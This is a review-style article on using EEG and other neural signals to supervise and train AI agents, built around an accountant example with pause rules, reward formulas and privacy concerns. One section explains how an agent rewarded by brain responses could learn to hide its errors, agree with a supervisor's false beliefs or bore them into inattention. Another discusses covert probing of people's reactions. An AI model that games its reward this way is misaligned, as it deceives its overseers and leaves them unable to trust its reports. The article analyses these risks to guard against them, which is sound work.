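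The results for gaze favour combining it with EEG. *Classification of Eye Fixation Related Potentials for Variable Stimulus Saliency* found that EEG and eye tracking provided complementary information about which items on a screen mattered to a person searching freely. *Prediction of Human-Computer Interaction Intention Based on Eye Movement and Electroencephalograph Characteristics* cites a study in which eye movements and EEG together predicted what people intended to do at a computer more accurately than eye movements alone. Neither result shows how much EEG would add for an agent, which would also have the text of its own actions, the user's past corrections and the mouse position.

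A decisive experiment would record all of these while people supervised an agent, then train one decoder with EEG and one without. Both would have to produce their estimates at the same moment and with the same number of false alarms. A third decoder, given EEG from the wrong moments, would test whether any improvement came merely from having more inputs. The experimenters should also give every participant an easy-to-reach stop button, because any sensor would seem useful if people had no easy way to stop the agent.

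### Signals as context, not commands

In *Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive AI*, Frish and Romanovych (2026), who work for the software company Softserve, propose that because these signals are weak, AI systems should treat signals from consumer headsets as context for adjusting their behaviour, not as commands. For example, an assistant might use a headset's signals to slow down or shorten its explanations, but not to approve a payment.

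Their framework rates a proposed use on four criteria: whether the system is non-invasive and meant for use outside the clinic, whether the signal provides context or control, whether the interaction tolerates errors and delays, and whether the researchers evaluated the interaction itself or only the decoder's accuracy. Estimating workload and adapting a game both score near the maximum of 4, while steering by imagined movement and turning EEG into text each score 2.

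The advice fits the worked example, where a flag that raises the estimated chance of an error from 5 to 17 per cent is reasonable to use as context but far too weak to treat as a command. Frish and Romanovych use "interaction bandwidth" loosely, to mean how effectively and reliably a signal influences a system's behaviour, and they do not measure it in bits.

Their own test of a four-electrode Muse 2 headband is weak support. The decoder had to distinguish mental effort from rest. It was right 47.25 per cent of the time on average when users' eyes were open, slightly worse than guessing, and 84.25 per cent at its peak when their eyes were closed. If effort and rest were equally common, these accuracies would correspond to about 0.002 and 0.37 bits per decision.

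Comparing an average with a peak exaggerates the difference, and the paper does not report how many people took part. Participants also had to keep their jaws relaxed and avoid blinking during the periods of effort, so the decoder may have separated effort from rest by muscle activity and blinks. The study did not compare the headband with a camera or any other non-neural signal. Frish and Romanovych conclude that the headband could serve as a "focus gate" for AI systems, but they base this on a result from people with their eyes closed, and supervising a spreadsheet requires looking at it.

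## What should an agent do with an uncertain reading?

When the detector in the worked example flags an action, there is a 17 per cent chance that the accountant has noticed an error. Whether the agent should ignore the flag, stop everything or do something in between depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how disruptive a needless interruption would be.

### When is a pause worth it?

Let *p* be the probability that the user has noticed an error, *B* the benefit of stopping that error and *C* the cost of a needless pause. On average, pausing gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so the agent should pause when

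*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With 40 right flags to 190 wrong ones, the benefit of a right flag (*B*) has to be more than 190/40, or about 4.8, times the harm of a wrong one (*C*). Solving the same inequality for *p*, the probability that a flag is right, gives a break-even probability of *C*/(*B* + *C*).

An agent can handle an uncertain reading with a version of a rule from the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value. Asking does less harm than acting wrongly but is less useful than acting correctly, so it tends to be best at intermediate probabilities. Users could set the probability above which LookOut asked and the higher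 one above which it acted.

The rule gives very different answers for different steps. Suppose a needless pause wastes 15 seconds of the accountant's time. The other figures in the table are also made up.

| Next step | What a timely pause saves | Break-even probability | After a flag (17%) | Without a flag (1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete rows that the accountant can restore | 10 seconds | 60% | Carry on | Carry on |
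| Email draft figures to a colleague | 150 seconds | 9% | Pause | Carry on |
| Pay a supplier 8,000 euros | 2 hours | 0.2% | Pause | Pause |

Pausing before the deletion saves little time because the accountant would object within seconds anyway and can undo it. Over 1,000 such deletions, an agent that paused at every flag would save 400 seconds and waste 2,850. Before the payment, the agent should ask regardless of what the EEG shows, because there is more than a 0.2 per cent chance that the accountant objects even to an unflagged payment.

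The detector changes the decision only for the email. In general, it matters when the benefit is between about 5 and 76 times the cost. The agent should never pause below that range and always pause above it. A company that knows which steps are dangerous can therefore make many of these decisions without a headset.

The rule also needs a real probability. One test question in *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) is whether an EEG agent can slow a medical robot whenever a workload score exceeds 75 and the confidence label is "high". The correct answer is no, because the system works offline, has no interface to a robot, and produces output that is not validated as a medical control signal. Even with an interface, the designer could not tell from a score above 75 and a "high" label how often the person is actually overloaded.

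*C* also changes with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deeply focused on something else, which raises the break-even probability. An agent might reasonably interrupt the accountant on a quiet afternoon about a doubt that it should not raise an hour before a tax deadline.

### From a note in the log to a handover

A full pause is only one option. Milder responses cost less when the reading is wrong, so weaker evidence can justify them.

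| Response | What the agent does | Confidence needed | Suitable level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the moment | Marks the deletion for the final summary | Any flag | Low |
| Recheck silently | Compares the forty rows with the original invoices | Any flag | Low or moderate |
| Slow down | Shows one step at a time | Several readings that agree | Moderate, especially when mistakes build on each other |
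| Ask | Puts a question while continuing with unrelated work | About 17 per cent, if a mistake costs at least five times as much as the question | Moderate |
| Pause | Takes no further steps until the accountant replies | Low if the next step is irreversible, high if it is easy to undo | High |
| Hand over control | Leaves the work to the accountant | A request or an unmistakable action, never EEG alone | Any level, if the accountant wants control |

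An agent can recheck its work without interrupting the user, but if it mistook refunds for duplicates, it may repeat the mistake by looking at the same columns again. The recheck should use different evidence, such as the invoice numbers. If a decoder could distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong method, the agent could also choose whether to check its instructions or its method.

Handing over control is a poor response to an uncertain reading. It gives the accountant more work, which makes things worse if they are already overloaded, and they may have to take over halfway through a calculation they haven't followed. They may also have already dropped the intention that the decoder detected.

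An agent that asks the user a question also needs to handle getting no answer. LookOut waited, then apologised and withdrew its question. It waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. Withdrawing the question was safe because the calendar simply stayed closed. An agent that asks "Shall I send this payment?" can do the same, but it must then leave the payment unsent.

### The Midas touch problem

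In some eye-controlled interfaces, users can't look at a button without pressing it. Designers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food. Passive brain-computer interfaces have the same problem, because users can't stop themselves from reacting to what they see. If an agent restored the forty rows whenever the accountant's EEG suggested surprise, the accountant couldn't be surprised by the deletion and still let it stand.

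*When Noticing Is Not a Command* (Nguyen and Mayer, 2026) addresses this problem in a design for a household cleaning robot. The robot is intended for people with motor or speech impairments, who may find it hard to press a button or speak to it. A user who notices a spill may want it cleaned up at once, or may prefer to wait because they are resting or have guests.

The robot would interpret the EEG twice. While the person looks around the room, a decoder estimates the probability *p*ᵣ that they have noticed something that may need cleaning. If *p*ᵣ exceeds a threshold *α*, the robot gives a small cue, such as a soft chime, a light or a turn towards the spill. Another decoder then uses the EEG after the cue to classify the person's reaction as "confirm", "veto" or "unsure". The robot cleans only if

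*p*ᵣ > *α* and *p*꜀ > *β*,

where *p*꜀ is the probability of "confirm" and *β* is a second threshold. In every other case it does nothing.

The second reading is easier to interpret than the first because it follows a cue whose content and timing are known, but the confirmation is still an uncertain estimate. Suppose the robot gives 100 cues and the person wants cleaning after 30 of them. If the second decoder recognises 80 per cent of these and wrongly infers consent after 20 per cent of the others, the robot cleans 38 times, 14 of them unwanted. That is far fewer than the 70 unwanted cleanings without the second step, but the person still needs another way to refuse when the robot misreads their EEG.

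Nguyen and Mayer have not yet tested the design. They propose a study in which a hidden experimenter controls the robot while participants wear EEG headsets. The same mess would appear when the participant is relaxing alone, concentrating or hosting guests, and participants would report afterwards whether they had wanted the robot to act. The study could show whether people like the cues, and it would provide recordings for testing whether EEG can distinguish noticing a mess from wanting it cleaned. The design depends on EEG being able to do this, which Nguyen and Mayer acknowledge is uncertain.

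They accept that doing nothing by default may delay useful help. If someone could slip on a spill, leaving it may do more harm than an unwanted cleaning. It is also less clear what doing nothing means for an agent that is already working. If the spreadsheet agent ignores an uncertain reading, it carries on, so its designers have to specify which steps need confirmation. Most office workers can confirm with a click.

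Brain-controlled robots also seem to work better when they share the work with their users. PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* reports on a study of different levels of shared control, though all its participants were healthy adults.

### Holding messages until the user is less busy

An agent can also use a reading to decide when to speak. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Robotic Cognitive Alignment enabled by Non-invasive Consumer Brain Computer Interfaces* (Jenkins, 2026) describes a Google proof of concept intended to keep robots and AI agents from interrupting people at bad moments. A consumer headset continuously measures the strength of the wearer's brain rhythms during a demanding task. When the software detects high workload, it pauses the main agent's sensory inputs and speech, while other agents continue with delegated work. When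 workload returns to baseline, the main agent delivers the waiting message.

Jenkins presents the results as preliminary evidence that such a system is feasible. To find out whether it helps people, researchers would need to compare it with an agent that holds messages for equally long at random times, and with one that waits for a pause in typing.

The idea is about two decades old. *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) presented Honeywell's Communications Scheduler, which managed incoming information for soldiers on foot according to an estimate of their mental capacity. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) reported an outdoor test of the scheduler with brain and heart sensors, and assessed the benefits and drawbacks of following social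 conventions about when to interrupt. In Avionics' *Q&A Lt. Cmdr. Dylan Schmorrow* (2005), Schmorrow explained that the computer held back low- and medium-priority messages when a soldier needed to concentrate, but still delivered high-priority ones.

#### Which messages must not wait?

An agent should hold a message only if the delay would do less harm than the interruption. A progress report can usually wait, but a warning that a payment will go out at five o'clock can't, unless the agent also holds the payment. The agent should immediately report security problems and any sign that it has gone beyond its instructions. Background agents that keep working during the hold shouldn't take irreversible steps that the accountant would normally have a chance to refuse.

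The accountant's workload may be high because they are trying to find out where the forty refunds went. In that case, an agent that waits for the workload to drop before explaining the deletion would prolong it. The agent should therefore deliver messages about what the accountant is trying to understand, even when their workload is high.

Putting an agent's inputs on hold can also prevent it from hearing the user say "stop", if those inputs include the microphone. The user's commands therefore need a channel that stays open whatever the workload reading. Each held message also needs a time limit, because a loose electrode could make workload appear high all afternoon. When the hold ends, the agent should combine related messages, since delivering twelve at once could overload the accountant again.

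### Why silence is not approval

An agent that pauses when it detects an error response should not assume that it is safe to continue when it detects none. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 actions are wrong and the accountant notices 50 of them. Before any reading, an action has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the worked detector raises no flag, the chance falls only to 6.5 per cent, because most errors that the accountant overlooks also pass without a flag. If the accountant is half-watching and notices just ten errors, the chance falls only to 9.3 per cent, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that the action was right.

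Gaze can show that someone wasn't looking, but not whether they knew enough to recognise a mistake. In the experiment described earlier, in which an AI contradicted people at random, the 34 participants were largely guessing whether faces were real or AI-generated. The AI was therefore wrong about half the time when it agreed with them. When there was no disagreement response on those trials, that showed only that the AI's answer matched the participant's guess.

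The response to disagreement also varied with the judgement being contradicted. On average, an early negative wave appeared when the AI contradicted a judgement of "fake". When it contradicted a judgement of "real", there was no clear early wave, but a later positive one appeared. A decoder that detected only the early wave could mistake disagreement for acceptance.

Participants also rated the AI's reliability after each block of trials. Changes in these ratings were related to EEG activity about half a second before the AI gave its answer, while participants were still making their own decision. The researchers suggest that people drew on their confidence in their own judgement when they rated the AI. If so, a high rating may mainly reflect that self-confidence.

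#### When the AI has misled the person

An agent's mistake may not produce the brain reaction that the agent is meant to detect. Zhu and colleagues concluded from averaged EEG that false statements that people accepted had not triggered the brain's usual fact-checking process.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when an AI gave bad advice. In virtual reality, seventeen people viewed a landscape from a drone and decided whether objects were targets. A red or blue marker showed the AI's opinion, and participants knew the AI could be wrong. After each decision, they rated their confidence.

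In dim light, when the AI was wrong, participants were right only 43.5 per cent of the time on average, and only about 58 per cent of the time even when they reported very high confidence. A confident click on "approve" is therefore also weak evidence if the agent's account of its work has misled the user.

When participants resisted the AI's wrong advice, their EEG showed a sharp response at the front of the head around the time they pressed the button. When they followed the advice, the response was much weaker. An agent that stopped only when it detected this response would stop for people who were already about to overrule the AI, and would continue when people had accepted its mistake.

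Baker and colleagues also looked for evidence that the brain had registered the object correctly. Even when participants followed the AI's wrong advice, average activity towards the back of the head differed between targets and other objects about 270 milliseconds after the marker appeared. The researchers simulated teams of eight by combining decisions from people who had worked separately. When the AI was wrong, a majority vote was right 42.6 per cent of the time, while a method that used only a decoder's output from EEG recorded before the decision was right 68.3 per cent of the time.

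The paper suggests using a mismatch between brain signals and behaviour to prompt people to think again. This is more promising than treating silence as approval, but the evidence comes from simulated teams. The EEG-only method was right 60.7 per cent of the time with two people, and an accountant usually works alone. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the decoder relied on under high workload. In one passage, it cites signs of effort at the front of the head and over the motor cortex; in others, it cites visual activity further back.

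An agent also can't detect its own errors in advance. Across all trials in dim light, combining EEG with people's decisions and confidence worked best, reaching 93.3 per cent in teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, the same combination reached only 63.2 per cent, less than EEG alone. Recognising a familiar object in a quarter of a second is also very different from working out that forty rows are refunds, where there may be no early "correct" perception for a decoder to recover.

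### When nobody is watching

Many agents now work for long periods without a person watching. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a tool called ScheduleWakeup, which lets an agent decide when to resume a repeated task. If the agent resumes and deletes forty rows while no one is watching, there is no error response for even a very good decoder to detect.

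Running several agents at once has a similar effect during the day. If the accountant supervises eight agents and divides their attention equally, each one goes unwatched for seven-eighths of the time. A detector that catches 80 per cent of noticed errors could catch at most about 10 per cent of all errors as they happen, even if the accountant noticed every error in the window they were watching. It would also need gaze data or some other evidence to identify which agent caused a reaction.

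The software should record "nobody watched this step" separately from "someone watched and showed no error response", and it shouldn't count either as approval. While nobody is watching, the agents can do work that is easy to undo, save restore points, and leave payments and outgoing emails for later.

When the accountant returns, they will react to a summary of the work, perhaps hours after the deletion. If each line of the summary links to the actions behind it, the agent can trace a reaction to "Removed 40 duplicates" back to the rows it deleted. The summary should also show some of those rows, with their minus signs, so that the mistake is visible.

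## Can agents be trained on these signals?

So far the agent has used each reading once, to decide whether to pause or ask. Developers could also save the readings and train the agent on them, so that it stops mistaking refunds for duplicates. Training tolerates noise better than live use does, because it averages over thousands of reactions. But it also pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour produces the best readings, which may not be good work.

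### How a brain response becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that is higher when things go well. Training adjusts how the program chooses actions to increase its total reward.

It is often easy to reward the final result, for example with 1 for a correct spreadsheet and 0 for a wrong one. But an agent that takes 60 actions before it receives a 0 learns little about which of them spoiled the work. A person's reaction to each action could fill that gap. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, from November 2025, calculates the reward at each step as

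*R* = *T* + *α*(0.5 − *p*),

where *T* is the ordinary task reward, *p* is the decoder's probability that the person has perceived an error, and *α* is the weight given to the brain signal. With *α* at 0.3, a *p* of 0.9 costs the agent 0.12 and a *p* of 0.2 earns it 0.09. If the decoder is completely unsure, at 0.5, the reward doesn't change.

Even a poor decoder can be useful here. If it outputs only 1 for "error" and 0 for "no error", and is right 70 per cent of the time, the term in brackets still averages higher after correct actions (+0.2) than after errors (−0.2). A perfect decoder would give +0.5 and −0.5.

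This only works if the decoder's mistakes are random. A decoder that responds to surprise will tend to penalise an unexpectedly good solution whenever the agent tries it, and more data won't correct that.

The brain signal also adds to the reward at every step, while the reward for success comes only once. A robot arm that hovers harmlessly at a *p* of 0.1 receives 0.12 per step, or 120 over 1,000 steps. If finishing the job gives a reward of 100 and ends the session, the arm gets more reward by hovering.

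### A robot arm and twelve old recordings

The November 2025 study tested this reward on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to pick up an object among obstacles and carry it to a goal. The baseline was an arm trained only on the task reward, which covered successes and collisions.

| Weight of the brain signal (*α*) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
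| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The researchers conclude that a moderate weight speeds up learning, while a high one makes the arm too cautious. They also say that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the average number of collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

The paper does not define the spreads. They are nearly as large as they can be for success rates with these averages, so they are probably standard deviations across individual results, most of them close to complete success or complete failure. Whether chance could explain the differences between settings depends on the number of independent results, which the paper doesn't state for this comparison. With five results per setting, the difference between 0.22 and 0.37 would be about 0.6 standard errors,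 which could easily be chance. Reaching two standard errors, the usual minimum, would take about 60 results per setting for that difference, over 300 for the difference between 0.37 and 0.30, and about 23 for the drop from 0.37 to 0.14.

So the brain signal may have helped at a weight of 0.3, but these figures don't show that 0.3 is the best weight. In a further test at that weight, the arm learned faster than the baseline with nearly all of the twelve decoders the researchers tried.

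The lead researcher's earlier work found a larger gain in a similar task. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the success rate in the last third of training was 0.00 with the task reward alone, 0.39 with the brain signal added, and 0.54 with a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path. Her thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in that task, and 0.7 worked best. The reward there used 1 − *p* instead of 0.5 − *p*, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but developers can't carry a weight over from one task to another.

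In all of this work, the simulated arm practised with replayed recordings, without anyone watching it learn. The recordings were of twelve people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, and the researchers also used them to build the decoders.

A recording can't react to what the arm has just done. For the replay to be informative, the software would have to choose an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, which would require it to identify mistakes without the EEG. If it played the recordings in a fixed order whatever the arm did, the reward would be noise. The November 2025 study mentions streaming the recordings in sequence and aligning them in time, but doesn't explain how the researchers matched them to the arm's actions. At best, the results show that a learning algorithm can cope with feedback as noisy as EEG, not that a person can teach a robot by watching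 it.

Recordings are more practical than live feedback because training ran for 250,000 steps, and at one reaction every two seconds a person would have to watch for about 139 hours.

### Predicting the reaction instead of recording it

A model that predicts people's reactions could replace the person as the source of feedback. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built one for driving in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. They recorded EEG from people in a virtual-reality simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They used data from 20 of the 32 people they recruited, excluding those who had motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the task. Sudden braking produced a positive wave 300 to 500 milliseconds later, which was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when an AI braked for them.

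The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road whether the driver's response would be strong or weak. It was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They used its predictions to train a self-driving agent, so no one had to wear a cap while the agent learned. The agent lost reward whenever the network predicted a strong response, in addition to the usual penalties for crashing and standing still.

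The agent was tested in a simulated town it had not seen in training, on a driving score with a maximum of 100.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitating human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Explicit human preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Three people spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of two-second clips to provide the explicit preferences. Zhuang and colleagues trained five models with each method. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across those five models, the improvement in emergency braking over ordinary reinforcement learning is almost four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement over explicit preferences is about 0.6 standard errors, so those two methods may be equally good.

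It is less clear that the brain data caused the improvement. Drivers probably respond more strongly when the car in front is close, so a network trained on their responses may only have learned to recognise a short gap, which can be measured directly in the simulator. To find out what EEG contributes, the researchers could train the same network on distance alone, or on the brain responses in shuffled order, and compare the resulting driving agents.

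The wave isn't a sign of disapproval either. A good driver should respond strongly to sudden braking. Penalising situations that provoke the response makes sense on the road, where most such situations are dangerous, but an accountant may respond just as strongly when an agent discovers a fraud.

### Can watching or reading replace a rating?

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* proposes a framework called NEURO-LOOP, which has not yet been used to train an agent. Its developers at Tufts University used fNIRS to record blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When people were watching, the agent performed well at first and at some point switched to bad actions. Decoders then used five to seven seconds of fNIRS data to classify the agent's performance as good or bad.

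The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, was 0.67, against 0.50 for guessing. But that score came from people whose data was also used to train the decoders. For new people, scores in the six conditions ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, no better than chance overall. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised the average from 0.49 to 0.55.

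Another analysis tried to predict how far the agent's actions were from good ones. It explained 77 per cent of the variation while people were watching, but it also failed on new people. Overlap between neighbouring stretches of the recordings may have inflated the 77 per cent figure.

The delay of fNIRS would also be a problem in training. If an agent acts ten times a second, the blood-oxygen response to a mistake peaks 50 to 60 actions later. The agent could learn that the whole attempt went badly, but it would have trouble learning which action to change.

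For language models, Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tried to infer preferences from people who were only reading. They used existing EEG from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. A decoder gave each sentence a score *s*, and training made it fit

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

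The decoder was a language model, so it could do much of this without brain data. It chose the right sentence of a pair 79.3 per cent of the time using the text alone and 82.9 per cent with EEG added. Replacing the EEG with random numbers lowered the figure to 75.4 per cent, so the gain didn't come just from having more inputs. Some of the gain may have come from eye movements, because the EEG features were tied to how long readers looked at each word.

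Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2, an older language model, to write more positive reviews. They report that it did about as well as a model trained on explicit human feedback. That comparison used 506 pairs, but all came from 47 sentences, so it provides far less evidence than 506 independent pairs would.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment treated the text with the more positive existing label as the "preferred" one. A reader who liked a negative review more would still be counted as preferring the positive one. The experiment shows that EEG can help a model recognise sentiment, but not that it can help a model learn what a particular reader wants.

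*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer, because its 21 participants compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle images and text. Real EEG predicted preferences better than noise did, but adding it to existing reward models, which predict preferences from the answers themselves, did not improve their predictions.

### Steering without training

A system can also use the signal while it runs, without changing the model. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, a person looks at an AI-generated image and a decoder uses EEG to estimate the probability that they are satisfied. If it is below 0.5, a language model examines the image, rewrites the prompt and has a new image made, up to five times. The decoder was trained on data from ten people who each rated 130 images, and it was about 81 per cent accurate.

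Five people then judged the results. With GPT-4o's image generator, they were satisfied with 65 per cent of first images and 92 per cent of final ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker generator, the share rose from 3 to 28 per cent.

The baseline is the first image, so the gain includes any benefit from trying again. Suppose each new image had an independent 65 per cent chance of satisfying the user, and a decoder with 80 per cent accuracy was used to determine when to stop. The final success rate would be about 88 per cent even if nobody improved the prompt. Assuming independence overstates the benefit of retrying, because some prompts are harder than others, but retrying could still account for most of the 92 per cent. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives only about 10 per cent, so rewriting the prompt probably helped.

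Neither figure shows how much the EEG contributes. The language model receives both the image and the original request, so it could decide whether to try again without the EEG. The results lack comparisons with a system that works this way and with one in which the user presses a button instead.

The researchers fitted the decoder to EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before participants pressed a key to give their rating, so its timing also depends on that key press. In real use, a key press would make the decoder unnecessary, but without one the software has to estimate when the person made up their mind. The system is intended for people who have difficulty speaking or moving, and even an unreliable yes-or-no signal could be useful to them, but all ten people who provided the EEG were healthy.

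### Is this a path to alignment?

Thorsten Zander claims that passive interfaces may be the most concrete path to AI alignment. That goes much further than any of these results, but the argument for it is reasonable. People find it hard to write down everything they want from an agent, and they rate only a small part of what it does. Their reactions to each step could reveal preferences they had never put into words, and show which of 60 actions went wrong. The cursor that found its target without commands is a small example.

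Zander's company would profit if AI developers accepted the argument. In July 2026 it had a data-collection project with Encord, which helps developers prepare AI training data. A large collection could partly solve the problem of old, small datasets, if the people recorded agree to that use. To be useful for agents, the recordings would need an exact log of each action, what the person thought of it on reflection, and whether it turned out to be right. Without the last two, developers could train an agent to avoid causing reactions but couldn't check whether avoiding them was a good idea.

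*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, considers fine-tuning AI systems on brain data as one of several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Others include copying how the brain represents and processes information, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside AI models. These don't depend on a user's approval of each action. The roadmap supports research on brain data but doesn't prioritize the reactions of people wearing headsets.

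The main weakness of Zander's claim is that a reaction reflects only what one person expected at one moment. If the accountant wrongly believes that the forty rows are duplicates and the agent correctly keeps them, the accountant may react as if to an error, and training will then penalise the right decision. A decoder that separated wrong goals from wrong methods, as Neural Value Alignment is meant to, would have the same problem, because the accountant can be wrong about either. The accounts also affect other people, such as customers waiting for refunds, whose brain signals are not recorded.

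Explicit ratings share this weakness, since people also give good ratings to convincing mistakes. But people can check the invoices or decide that their first impression was unfair before giving a rating, while an error response is over too quickly for them to do either.

### What an agent could learn from a calm brain

An agent can earn more reward by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to notice. Suppose the decoder's output averages 0.7 when the accountant notices a wrong deletion and 0.3 otherwise. Suppose also that the accountant notices 80 per cent of wrong deletions if the agent shows the rows, but 5 per cent if it only reports "Removed 40 duplicates".

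| What the agent does | Deletions that are wrong | Deletions noticed as wrong | Average of 0.5 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the rows | 10% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Shows the rows and halves its errors | 5% | 4% | 0.184 |
| Hides the rows | 10% | 0.5% | 0.198 |

The agent gets more reward for hiding the rows than for halving the errors. It can learn to hide them without intending to deceive. If it sometimes writes short summaries and sometimes detailed ones, training will favour the short ones because they bring more reward.

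An agent could also learn to please its supervisor. If the accountant has a mistaken belief about tax, agreeing with it causes less surprise than correcting it. The studies of false statements and bad advice suggest that people who accept a mistake tend to show little or no error response, so a plausible falsehood could be rewarded as much as the truth. An agent could even increase its reward by being so dull that its supervisor stops paying attention.

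None of the experiments in this section could have revealed such behaviour, because the robot arm had no live audience to deceive and the driving agent had only a model of one. The arm's low success rate and few collisions at a weight of 0.5 may be a mild example of a related problem, if the arm earned its reward by attempting less.

### Limiting the damage

Developers could keep the signal out of training and use it only to evaluate finished agents. This removes most, but not all, of the pressure to hide mistakes. If a company builds twenty versions of an agent and releases the one that causes the fewest error responses, it may well pick the version that hides its mistakes best.

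If they do train on the signal, they can cap its weight. The cap should apply to the total over a whole task, because small rewards at every step can add up to more than the reward for finishing. They can also check the work itself. In the example above, with *α* at 0.3, the agent that hides the rows gets 0.0042 more reward per deletion than the one that halves its errors. Suppose an auditor checks deletions at random and subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for each wrong one found. The careful agent would then get the higher reward if the auditor checked more than about one deletion in twelve.

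Auditing errors doesn't reward honesty, though. An agent that halved its errors would still get more reward if it hid the deleted rows than if it showed them. It is safer to have separate software display every deleted row in the same format, so that the agent can't choose whether to show them.

The signal may be most useful for choosing what to ask people about. The detector in the worked example flagged 230 of 1,000 actions, including 40 of the 50 errors the accountant had noticed. Asking about 230 actions chosen at random would turn up only 11 or 12 of them. At the end of the day, developers could show the accountant the flagged actions, along with a few unflagged ones to catch errors that both the accountant and the detector had missed, and train the agent on the answers. An answer such as "Those were refunds" is much more useful for training than a *p* of 0.7 because it explains the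 error, and the accountant has had time to check it.

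## Who consents, and what else do the signals give away?

The accountant knows what they tell the agent by typing "Those were refunds", but not what they reveal if a headset also records their brain's response to every row on the screen. These responses are involuntary, the accountant can't tell which ones the software has interpreted, and the recording may contain information that nobody can decode yet.

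### Why agreeing to a headset is different from clicking

Colorado passed the first US state law on brain data, *Concerning Protecting the Privacy of Individuals' Biological Data* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The law states that collecting neural data "always involves involuntary disclosure of information", and that people who agree to a narrow use are unlikely to know how much they are sharing.

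The accountant also can't check whether the decoder was right. If the agent's log shows that they doubted a payment at 10:42, they may not remember any doubt. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that users are unusually open to manipulation because they can't observe or verify how a system interprets their signals.

Consent given today may also cover more than anyone intended. A consumer headset that samples each of its 14 electrodes 128 times a second records about 6.5 million measurements an hour. An agent that needs only one error estimate per action uses very few of them. If the company keeps the rest, it can run a better decoder on them in five years, for a purpose the accountant never considered.

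That risk is limited because much of the recording is noise that no future decoder will turn into information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, and that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts. But according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), analysts can use brain data to detect depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which an employer might hold against someone.

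### Probing

An agent can also display something purely to measure the person's reaction. Krol and Zander (2019) call this cognitive probing in *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics*. A probe is anything the computer does or uses to learn from the person's brain response. Probing may help the person. For example, a computer could learn that certain notifications raise someone's workload and hold them back when that person is busy. The cursor that found its target without commands also worked by probing.

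Krol and Zander's other example is an electronic book that detects a reader's response to each passage, infers which character they like best and rewrites the rest of the story accordingly. The reader never states this preference and may not be aware of it.

An office agent could do something similar with budgets. Suppose it drafts some budgets that cut travel and others that cut training, and a decoder correctly identifies which cut the accountant minds more 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 15 independent readings would be right 95 per cent of the time, so a signal too unreliable to stop a single deletion may be good enough to build a profile of the accountant.

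The calculation is optimistic because reactions tend to fade with repetition and some errors will recur. Repeated readings also help only if each one contains some information. Decoders have failed to tell agreement from disagreement with moral comments, so averaging their output would not reveal the accountant's politics.

Krol and Zander point out that probes can be hidden and that people may be unable to suppress their responses. They want employees to control all access to the results, including individual responses and any general model built from them, and they want regulation in place before employers use probes. Their text is a conference abstract that was not peer reviewed, but the demand is notable because Zander's company develops this technology.

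### What a gaming headset revealed

In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Martinovic, Davies and colleagues tested whether probing could extract private information. They imagined a dishonest developer who publishes an app for a consumer headset. Such apps could read the raw EEG and choose what appeared on the screen, and an AI agent connected to a headset could do both too.

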